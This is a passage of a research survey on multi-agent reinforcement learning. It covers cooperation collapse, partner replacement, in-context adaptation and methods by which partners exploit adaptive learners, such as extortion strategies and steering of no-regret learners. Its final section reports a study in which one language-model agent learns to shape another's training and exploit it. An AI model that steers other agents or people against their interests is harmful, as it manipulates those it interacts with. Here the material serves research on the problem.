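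Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of exploration in a prisoner's dilemma with 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent played with its four neighbors. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned 0. If only one agent defected, it earned 1 + D and the cooperator earned −D, so a larger D increased both the temptation to defect and the cooperator's loss.

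All 900 agents shared one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimated the value of each action from the agent's previous action and those of its neighbors. An update based on one agent's experience therefore changed every other agent's policy too.

The agents chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes choices more random. The temperature fell over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee measured exploration by B, the average temperature over the first half of that decline. They then turned learning off, recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

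With D at 0.25, cooperation stayed relatively high until B reached about 0.2, then steadily declined. The transition was gradual, so Weng and Lee defined collapse as cooperation below 55%. Cooperation collapsed in milder dilemmas when the agents had explored more. Changing the population size, network size or learning settings did not remove the decline.

Training remained stable, but the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent chooses the better action 73% of the time if the estimates differ by 0.1, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.01. An agent with no preference cooperates half the time, which counts as collapse under the 55% criterion.

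Weng and Lee report that cooperation still declined when agents always chose the action with the higher estimate. But they say they did this by setting the temperature to 1, which makes choices more random under their formula. The check therefore does not establish that the network had learned to defect.

The network's internal representations also deteriorated. The activity associated with cooperation and defection occupied partly separate regions when agents explored little, but became diffuse when they explored a lot. However, a measure of how neatly the activity formed two clusters rose at intermediate exploration before falling, so it did not track the decline in cooperation. The clusters were formed without regard to the agents' chosen actions, and Weng and Lee attribute the rise to most situations being treated alike as defection became dominant.

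Weng and Lee tried two ways of delaying the collapse. The first was to give the network more information. A neighbor's defection may reflect exploration early in training and a settled policy later, but the network cannot tell which from its original input. When they added both the temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation stayed stable and rose slightly as exploration increased. Adding progress alone helped only at intermediate levels of exploration, and adding temperature alone reduced cooperation below the baseline when exploration was strong.

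The second divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Greater exploration then no longer made cooperation collapse in milder dilemmas, and the trend partly reversed. But these agents cooperated much less from the start, so Weng and Lee had to lower their criterion for collapse from 55% to 15%.

Cooperation was low at every exploration level in a small-world network, which has some long-range links, but a random network with four neighbors per agent gave almost the same results as the grid. The paper's abstract, however, says that random networks eliminate cooperation.

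### Replacement at test time with a shared reward

An agent can also fail with a new partner after training. The partner may be willing to cooperate but do so in an unfamiliar way.

In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to receive a parcel and a second policy to hand it over. The giver shared the receiver's reward, with some added penalties for its own movements, so the two had almost no conflict of interest. The table shows the receiver's success rate in two separate training runs, measured without further learning.

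| Giver | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own training partner | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| The giver from the other run | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar scripted givers | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Scripted givers that start early and move quickly and smoothly | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| The receiver's own partner, starting one second late | 6.0% | 33.5% |

The last row isolates timing as the cause. Waiting delays the reward, so both trained givers had learned to start immediately, and the receivers had learned to reach for the parcel at a particular moment. The receiver from the first run met the parcel 30 cm from the intended handover point, instead of 9 cm, when its usual partner started late, and its hand was already 42% closed. It formed a stable grasp in 13% of attempts, down from 99%.

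Training with up to eight earlier versions of the giver hadn't prevented this, because those versions all used the same timing. Khoshnazar and colleagues conclude that testing a receiver with these earlier versions, or with givers from sibling runs, overstates its robustness about threefold. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) had already found that, in another cooperative task, training with an ensemble of policies did not stop agents from overfitting to their partners.

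The repair made the giver wait a random time of up to one second, which the receiver could not observe directly. After 300 more training updates with these delays, success with unfamiliar scripted givers rose to 80.5% and 80.0% in the two runs, compared with 35.0% and 41.0% after the same amount of extra training without delays. The receiver also improved with givers that started later than any it had trained with, but it still succeeded less than 5% of the time with a giver that withdrew if the parcel moved too far before release. All these results come from simulation.

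Training on varied tasks may not prepare an agent for new partners. In a cooperative foraging game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that agents trained in many environments coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they performed about half as well as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners.

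### Replacement at test time when interests conflict

The clearest test of partner replacement in a repeated social dilemma comes from a pricing game in which two sellers both profit from high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation in this game means colluding at customers' expense. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, each choosing among 15 prices in response to both sellers' previous prices. They then turned learning off and matched sellers from different pairs.

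Average collusion fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one, on a scale where 0 is the price in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly price. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. To sustain collusion, the sellers therefore had to agree on a price and also respond compatibly whenever they were not already charging it.

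Each seller's policy covers 225 possible pairs of previous prices, but the original partners visited few of them once exploration faded. A new partner can lead the seller to pairs about which it has learned almost nothing. The sellers' apparent punishment of undercutting was not a general policy either. They reacted in much the same way when a partner raised its price, and 77% undercut a grim-trigger partner within four rounds, which permanently ended its cooperation.

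This kind of breakdown can be partly reversed if learning continues. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which sellers kept learning after being matched with new partners. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found a similar collapse when they re-matched sellers with learning turned off. Collusion survived in some settings when each seller could respond only to its own previous price. This restriction forced the sellers to learn simpler patterns that depended less on a particular partner, but it also left them unable to retaliate when a rival undercut them.

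Replacement does little harm when a task requires no coordination. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) swapped agents between independently trained pairs in several grid games. In Laser Tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, average reward fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. In Gathering, where players collect apples, it fell by only 0.3%.

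*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a collection of multi-agent games, including social dilemmas, for testing trained agents with players they have never met. In "resident" scenarios, the unfamiliar players are a minority, which tests whether existing cooperation continues when they are present. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the majority, and the trained agent may have to follow their conventions.

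Training with more partners does not always help agents in games with partly conflicting interests. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) tested agents with unfamiliar partners in one such game, HarvestPatch. Average individual reward was 191.6 for agents trained in populations of one and 184.2 for those trained in populations of eight, with standard deviations above 30.

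In these tests, the agent meets an unfamiliar partner at the start of an episode. Replacing the partner partway through would add another difficulty, because the agent's recent observations would still be of the previous partner.

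## Adapting to a new partner from memory within an episode

A neural network with fixed weights can adapt to different partners if its actions depend on the history it has observed. This is called in-context adaptation. Some networks keep that history in a recurrent state, a list of numbers that they update at every step. Others read a stored record of recent steps or episodes, called a context, before each action. Nearly all the evidence on partner switches comes from shared-reward games, where a partner gains nothing by misleading the agent, whereas it might in the prisoner's dilemma.

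### How fixed weights can produce changing behavior

A recurrent network combines two functions:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t) and a_t ~ π(a | h_t)

One function updates the state h using the latest observation o_t, which can include the agent's previous action and reward. A second function chooses an action based on h. Training sets the weights of both functions, and only h changes during play.

To make such a network adaptive, researchers train it with many partners, usually drawing a new one for each episode without giving the network the partner's identity. If the partners call for different responses, no single response earns the most reward with all of them. The network does better if its state records what distinguishes the partners and its actions depend on that record. A network that trains with only one partner gains nothing from recording such differences.

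The result is like Bayesian policy reuse with the belief, the library and the rule for choosing a response merged into one network. After the partner switches policies, new observations gradually change the network's state, and the agent's actions change with it, without a separate step to detect the switch. The designer has no detection threshold to set, but also no known false alarm rate and no guarantee that the state will change quickly enough.

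How quickly a network adapts to a new partner depends on its training. As with the Bayesian beliefs described earlier, an agent recognizes a switch much faster if it allows for one than if it assumes a fixed partner. Training rewards this faster updating only if partners sometimes switch during an episode. With or without such switches in training, adapting to one partner from memory doesn't overwrite what the network has learned about others, as further training with a sequence of partners can.

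### Networks trained with one partner per episode

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tested recurrent networks in two shared-reward games. In the first, two players each choose one of five levers, and both get 1 point if they match. Neither can reuse a lever until it has tried all five, and each partner repeats its own fixed order. In the second, a speaker sees which of five landmarks carries a reward and sends a message to a listener, who must pick that landmark. Each partner uses its own code. Each game has 120 possible partners. The networks trained with 60 of them and met the other 60 only in testing.

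Networks that received their own last action and reward as inputs scored about 35 out of 50 in both games, compared with 10 for random choice. Networks without the reward input scored below 10, because they had no signal showing whether their responses suited the partner.

Although all the networks had trained with one partner per episode, they also coped when the partner changed partway through. But in the speaker-listener game, they adapted to later partners much more slowly than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat their all-zero initial state as a sign of a new partner. After a switch, that sign is missing and the state still holds evidence about the old partner. The researchers proposed adding a change-point detector to reset the state. The slowdown didn't appear in the lever game, so memory of an old partner doesn't always noticeably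 harm adaptation.

### Networks trained with switches

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) included switches in training. Its agents played Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a reward for delivering soup. The two tasks were putting ingredients into a pot and serving the soup. Partners differed in how quickly they could do each task, and the agent could choose at any moment which task its partner did.

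Each episode in the switching experiment lasted 600 steps. In half of the training episodes, the partner changed at a random point between steps 180 and 420. In the test, a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested, and the agent shifted its partner's work from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving.

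This is good evidence that a recurrent state can track a change, but the test closely resembled training. It had a single switch, in the middle of the training range. Because the new partner's strengths were the reverse of the old one's, an agent could also have passed by swapping tasks whenever its partner slowed down. The partners differed only in speed, so the result is little evidence of whether the agent could adapt to a partner that adopts a new convention, such as leaving ingredients in a different place.

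In a separate experiment with fixed partners, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a partner's two speeds from the agent's recurrent state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience. They worked best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign their partner's task. They did less well on agents trained with a single partner, and worst on agents that had trained with varied partners but had no control over the task.

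Partner models therefore formed mainly when the agent could influence what its partner did. This fits how training works, since knowing that a partner is slow at serving is more useful to an agent that can give it another job. Training with varied partners isn't enough to produce these models if the differences between partners have little bearing on the agent's own choices.

The agent can adapt without watching its partner directly. In another experiment, agents could observe only their own square and what they were holding, and their partners ranged from competent to erratic. With unfamiliar partners, agents that had trained with this variety delivered 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory.

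### When old context becomes a burden

Remembering more helps an agent identify a fixed partner, but after a switch the same memory favors the wrong response. The problem is easy to see in PACE, a method from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. PACE summarizes everything the agent has observed and done with its partner as an average:

z = g[(1/N) Σ_n (1/T_n) Σ_t f(o_{n,t}, a_{n,t})]

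Here N is the number of episodes in the context, T_n is the length of episode n, and f and g are small neural networks. Every episode has equal weight, so if the partner changes after five episodes, the first full episode with the new partner makes up only a sixth of the average. After five episodes with the new partner, the old partner still accounts for half.

PACE's solution is to clear the context when performance drops. It compares the latest episode's result, R_i, with the best and worst results so far, and clears the context if

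R_i < 0.8 × best + 0.2 × worst.

If the best result so far is 1 and the worst is 0, any result below 0.8 triggers a reset. The agent then has an unknown partner and an empty context, as it did in training. This is essentially the combination that Charakorn and colleagues had proposed, with a simple rule in place of a statistical test. Like other detectors, the rule can raise false alarms, which here erase useful evidence, and it misses switches that don't change the agent's reward.

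Ma and colleagues tested the rule in a version of Overcooked in which a counter separates the players and a wall limits what each can see. Each partner prefers one of nine recipes and handles only the ingredients and dishes for it. The agent may have to visit another part of the kitchen to discover the recipe, and the game gives no reward for doing so. During training, PACE therefore tries to identify the current partner from the context and gives the agent a bonus equal to the probability PACE assigns to the correct partner. The bonus shrinks towards zero as training proceeds. Without it, the success rate with stable partners fell from 0.553 to 0.173, so memory was not enough if the agent hadn't learned to look for evidence.

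In the switching test, the partner changed without notice after the fifth of ten episodes. PACE's success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.120 for a plain recurrent network with memory across episodes and 0.116 for one that also learned to predict its partner's observations and actions. But these two networks had achieved only about 0.1 with stable partners, so they had adapted little even without a switch. PACE's 0.435 also appears to be an average over all ten episodes. If PACE did as well in the first five as it usually does with a stable partner, its success rate in the last five was only about 0.32.

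A network can instead discard old evidence on a fixed schedule. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a "Coordination Transformer" that keeps only the last five episodes. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can draw on any part of its context when choosing an action. The training data came from 36 partners, each paired with a policy that had learned the best response to it. During training, the model receives several episodes from one pairing and must predict what the best-responding policy would do in a separately chosen situation. This requires it to infer what kind of partner is present rather than just continue the recorded episode.

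CooT averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar partners across five Overcooked kitchens, compared with 56.2 for HSP, which trains one recurrent policy with a varied population. CooT improved over the first 15 episodes and then held steady. Of 36 human participants, 18 chose it as the best of four artificial partners.

The switching test used one kitchen and three types of partner. An "active" partner dislikes staying on the same square, a "still" partner likes staying on the same square, and a "dish-averse" partner avoids picking up dishes. The table shows how many episodes CooT needed to return to its normal score with the new partner.

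| Old partner | New partner: active | New partner: still | New partner: dish-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | – | 6 | 6 |
| **Still** | 5 | – | 2 |
| **Dish-averse** | 2 | 1 | – |

Recovery took 3.67 episodes on average. Three of the six recoveries took five or six episodes, which is about how long the old partner's episodes take to leave the context. In those cases, CooT may have recovered only because the old evidence was gone. The recoveries in one or two episodes are more impressive, unless the old response already suited the new partner.

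Recovery here also means that CooT returned to its own usual level, which averaged 47% of the best-response score in this kitchen. With stable partners in the same kitchen, HSP did slightly better, averaging 41.1 points to CooT's 38.3. The switching test did not compare CooT with any other method.

CooT performed worse when its context held more than five episodes, even though the partners in that test never switched. Wang and colleagues attribute this to partners changing their behavior in response to CooT's adaptation, which makes earlier episodes a poorer guide to how they behave now.

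They also tested PACE with stable partners, and it improved only marginally over time. It averaged 36.0 points across the five kitchens, far below HSP. They suggest that PACE relies too heavily on matching a new partner to one from training. In PACE's original tests, the unfamiliar partners had preferences drawn from the same nine recipes as the training partners. When Ma and colleagues reduced the training partners' recipes from nine to two while keeping 18 partners, success fell to 0.193. PACE's learned exploration may also have mattered less in the newer tests, because players in standard Overcooked can see the whole kitchen.

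### A benchmark in which agents hardly adapted

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much less encouraging result in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They used OvercookedV2, in which each player sees only a five-by-five area, the required recipe changes after each delivery, and a wrong delivery loses points. They tested two main methods. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on records of an agent improving with a partner, in the hope that it will reproduce the improvement during play. The decision-pretrained transformer, on which CooT is based, learns to predict an expert's action from a context. They also tested an offline version of AMAGO, which learns from the same records but is trained to maximize reward instead of imitating actions.

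The training data came from 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules, and each kept the same policy throughout. The table shows average scores.

| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Offline AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

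Scores stayed almost flat over 100 episodes, with every method showing only a small average gain from the first 20 episodes to the last 20. Larger networks, longer contexts and a recurrent memory made little difference. The partners never changed, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recover when its partner switches policy. But an agent that can't adapt to a fixed partner over 100 episodes is unlikely to adapt to one that changes after five episodes.

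The benchmark's rule-based partners were less familiar to the agents than the test partners in the more successful studies. They typically chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of all situations, whereas CooT's test partners came from the same pool of policies as its training partners. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jing and colleagues also tested new partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. The agents scored moderately better with these partners but still showed no strong improvement during play.

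Some of the benchmark's partners also left little room for adaptation. The most capable type could deliver soup almost alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the two transformers scored exactly 40 with this partner, while an agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40. A flat curve at that level doesn't show whether a transformer had identified its partner. Another kitchen clearly did leave something to learn. Random actions averaged 0 there, while algorithm distillation averaged −7.9 and the decision-pretrained transformer −15.9, and both methods kept losing points without correcting their behavior.

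The training method may matter too. PACE, the agents in the 2021 study and the agents built by Mon-Williams and colleagues all learned by playing with partners, so they could discover which actions produced useful evidence. The benchmark's agents learned only from records of other agents. CooT also learned only from such records, but in kitchens where it could see its partner without searching. Limited visibility doesn't fully explain the benchmark's flat scores, since they remained flat when Jing and colleagues gave the transformers their partner's actions directly.

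The benchmark did not include CooT or PACE, so it doesn't show whether they would have failed under the same conditions. Together, the results suggest that an agent can adapt in context when its partners resemble those in training and it has both useful evidence and a reason to act on it. They don't show that having a memory and training with many partners are enough.

### Calculating a response to a known change

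Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, adjust the weights instead of the context. Their method applies when a number κ, or a short list of numbers, describes the partner's behavior. If θ stands for the agent's policy parameters and κ changes by Δκ, the new policy is approximately

θ_new ≈ θ_old + SΔκ, where S = −H⁻¹M.

H is the curvature of the agent's expected reward J at its current best policy, and M is how the slope of J changes with the partner's behavior. The slope is zero at the best policy, so when κ changes, θ has to change enough to keep the slope at zero. This gives HS + M = 0, from which the formula follows.

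The pushing task from Qu and colleagues is a simple example. If an agent contributes effort a₁ and its partner a₂, the agent's payoff is −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² − ½a₁². Its best effort is (1 − a₂)/2, or 0.3 when the partner contributes 0.4. Here H is −2 and M is −1, so S is −½. If the partner's effort falls by 0.2, the formula raises the agent's effort by 0.1 to 0.4, which is exactly the new best response. In more complicated games, the formula gives only an approximation, which becomes less reliable as the change in the partner's effort gets larger.

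Calculating H and M exactly requires following the effect of a change through every later step of the game. Shi and colleagues follow it for a limited number of steps and treat the expected reward after that as fixed. They prove that the upper bound on the resulting error never rises as the number of steps increases, and reaches zero when the calculation covers the whole game.

In their test, which was not a shared-reward game, the agent controlled two attackers, one of which secretly held a key. κ measured how much a defender relied on its belief about which attacker had it. For six changes in κ, the adjusted policy earned 0.21 to 0.66 more on average than the old policy before any further training, even though the calculation covered only one step ahead. The advantage lasted through later training in several cases and gradually narrowed in others.

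The method needs far more information than a network that adapts from memory. It requires the old and new values of κ, or some way to estimate them, and a model of how the game unfolds with the old partner and how that would change with κ. It could help an agent that knows its partner's new settings, but it can't detect that the partner has changed.

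## How a partner can exploit an agent that adapts

An agent that adapts to its partner also gives the partner a way to influence it. The argument that this makes the agent exploitable has three premises:

1. The agent's future behavior depends on what it observes.
2. Its partner controls part of what it observes.
3. The partner knows, or can learn, how the agent's behavior depends on those observations.

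It follows that the partner can steer the agent by choosing actions for their effect on its later behavior.

The first premise holds for any adaptive agent and for fixed policies that respond to history, such as tit-for-tat. Ignoring history does not protect an agent, since an unconditional cooperator is the easiest to exploit. The second premise always holds with two players, though a partner has less control over an agent that learns from many others. The third is the most doubtful, because a partner usually sees only the agent's actions, not its payoffs or its learning rule.

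A partner can steer an agent without harming it. In a shared-reward game, for example, the partner can only raise its own reward by raising the agent's too. Exploitation requires a fourth premise, that the partner gains by steering the agent towards something worse for the agent.

### Exploiting slow detection and quick forgiveness

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma retaliates only after two defections in a row and forgives after one cooperation. Its partner repeats defect, defect, cooperate.

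| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's action | D | D | C | D | D | C | |
| Agent's action | C | C | D | C | C | D | |
| Partner's payoff | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Agent's payoff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5/3 |

The partner earns more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. The same strategy fails against tit-for-tat, which retaliates after one defection. A partner that alternates between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average.

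More generally, suppose the agent retaliates after k defections in a row and forgives after m cooperations. A partner that defects k times and then cooperates m times averages 5k/(k + m), which exceeds 3 only if m is less than 2k/3. An agent that takes longer to retaliate therefore has to forgive more slowly. With k = 2, requiring two cooperations instead of one cuts the partner's average from 3.33 to 2.5.

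But the partner can do even better by never provoking retaliation. If it alternates between defection and cooperation, it never defects twice in a row, so the agent always cooperates. The partner averages 4 and the agent 1.5, no matter how slowly the agent forgives.

An agent that accumulates evidence would catch this pattern. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, each defection added 2.303 to the sum, each cooperation subtracted 0.642, and the alarm came at 4.605. An alternating partner that starts with a defection would trigger the alarm in the fifth round. A partner that knows these numbers can avoid the alarm by defecting once every five rounds, because four cooperations bring the sum back to zero. The partner then earns 3.4 a round indefinitely, while the agent earns 2.4. A lower threshold would prevent this but cause more false alarms with honest partners.

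### Extortion

A partner can also exploit an agent without knowing its thresholds. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe policies that make full cooperation the agent's best response while taking the larger share of the gains. An extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, as in this example:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Change from previous round | Extortioner's payoff minus 1 | Agent's payoff minus 1 |
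|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts the previous action as 1 if the extortioner cooperated and 0 if it defected. In every row, the change equals the extortioner's payoff above 1 minus three times the agent's, divided by 26. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. Whatever the agent does, the average payoffs therefore satisfy

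s_E − 1 = 3(s_A − 1),

where s_E is the extortioner's payoff and s_A is the agent's.

If the agent always defects, the extortioner eventually stops cooperating and both earn 1 per round. If the agent always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The agent then earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, per round on average, and the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73.

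An extortioner can replace the factor of 3 with any χ above 1. With a fully cooperative agent, the payoffs are

s_E = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and s_A = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

As χ grows, the agent's payoff falls towards 1 and it loses its reason to cooperate. The extortioner can never average more than 13/3.

Press and Dyson simulated agents that made small changes to raise their own payoffs against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 and the agent ended with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

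Press and Dyson also found policies that fix the agent's payoff regardless of what it does. For example, a partner with cooperation probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the table, holds the agent to an average payoff of 2. A partner could reward any behavior it chose by slowly switching between such policies. They suggest that it could tie the agent's payoff to an arbitrary property of the agent's last 1,000 moves.

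Some learners don't give in to extortion. An agent that compares actions one round at a time will learn to defect, because defection always gives the higher immediate score, and both players will then score 1. Extortion works on agents that learn the longer-term benefit of cooperating, including some that adapt in context. However, agents that try to extort each other can end up cooperating.

### Steering a no-regret learner

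A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a partner can earn from such a learner.

A partner can commit to a fixed mix of actions and wait for the learner to settle on its best response. The partner's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn this way. In the earlier game with Up and Down, the row player earned 2 by always playing Down and 3 by always playing Up. If it instead plays Up in slightly more than a third of rounds, chosen at random, the column player still does best by choosing Right. The row player then earns almost (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 4) = 11/3. The column player gets only about 2/3, compared with 1 at the one-shot equilibrium of Down and Left.

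Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs. The partner can sometimes do better if the learner is "mean-based", which means that it nearly always chooses the action with the best total so far. Several popular algorithms work this way. Here is a slightly simplified version of their example, with the partner choosing the row and its payoff listed first:

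| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

1. During the first half, Left has the best total, so the learner chooses it. By round 500, the totals that each action would have earned are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.
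2. After about five rounds of Bottom, Left has lost its lead and the learner moves to Right.
3. Middle would now pay the learner 1 a round, but its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the end of the game. The partner earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds.

The partner therefore averages about 0.99 a round. The learner earns about 0 and has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Like the stag hunter that averaged over its whole past, the learner gives too much weight to old evidence.

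Swap regret, a stricter measure, also counts what the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can't average more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game.

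These strategies assume that the partner knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever method the partner uses without knowing which game it is in, some no-regret learner will keep it well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two. The partner can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. For example, if the learner has two actions and each update raises its payoff, the partner can estimate the payoffs from the learner's responses and then commit to a suitable mix of actions.

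Finding that mix can still take too long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially against learners with low swap regret. Low swap regret limits what a partner can gain, but it can also let the partner find the mix in fewer rounds. Steering can also be less profitable when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the steering player gets less than its Stackelberg value.

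### What policy regret adds

In the 1,000-round example, the partner followed a fixed schedule. For partners that react to the agent, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret, the measure introduced earlier. In terms of payoffs, it is

P(T) = max_a Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t).

Here u_t is the payoff in round t, which can depend on all the agent's actions up to and including that round. The first sum is the total payoff the agent would have received by playing a in every round. Ordinary regret uses u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) in the first sum, which ignores how the partner would have reacted if the agent had also played a in earlier rounds.

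If the partner's memory is limited, the agent can keep its policy regret low by repeating one action for a block of several rounds and learning only from the block's average payoff.

With a tit-for-tat partner and blocks of ten rounds, cooperating earns an average of 3 per round after a block of cooperation and 2.7 after a block of defection. Defecting earns 1.4 and 1 in the same two cases. The agent can therefore learn that cooperation earns more over a block, even though defection earns more in any single round. But using blocks also slows its learning. If its ordinary regret over T rounds grows as √T, the bound on its policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464.

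Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret can rule out low ordinary regret, and vice versa. In their example, if the agent chose the same action in the last two rounds, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. Repeating one action forever is the best plan, but its ordinary regret is high because switching in any single round always looks better. They also prove that this conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices depend only slightly on the last few rounds, but a partner trying to steer the agent has no reason to use such an algorithm.

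Low policy regret doesn't protect an agent from extortion either. Against the extortioner with χ = 3, constant cooperation earns 21/11 a round, so an agent with low policy regret must earn nearly that much. The extortioner then gets nearly 41/11. Policy regret holds the partner's way of responding fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the agent could make the partner adopt a fairer policy.

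### Opponent shaping between language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can learn to steer another's training. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each action by producing a single token.

The ordinary learner received the rules and the previous round's actions. It updated its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode to increase its reward. The shaper also received a running count of outcomes across five episodes. It updated only after the fifth, to increase its total reward over all five. It could therefore learn how its actions affected the other model's updates.

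The researchers then had each trained pair play 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected while the other cooperated received 4, not 5.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
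| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. This scored more than extortion, which could score at most 11/3 with these payoffs. The learner scored far less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The learner also lost almost every round of matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. A no-regret learner wouldn't lose this badly over a long game, so these results show how badly a learner without that guarantee can do.

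Extra information alone did not explain the results. When one ordinary learner received a count of earlier outcomes in the current episode, both players still earned 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping also worked against learners that began with different tendencies to cooperate.

The last two rows show that shaping can benefit both agents. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of stag hunt runs, but a shaper and a learner consistently hunted stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, so it had no temptation to defect, and it taught a learner with the usual payoffs to cooperate too. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, but that led to an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated and the learner defected.

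These experiments used one small model and simple two-action games, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. The shaper also trained with the learner it exploited. The clearest risk is to agents that keep training on their interactions, since this form of shaping works through weight updates.

### Defenses and their cost with honest partners

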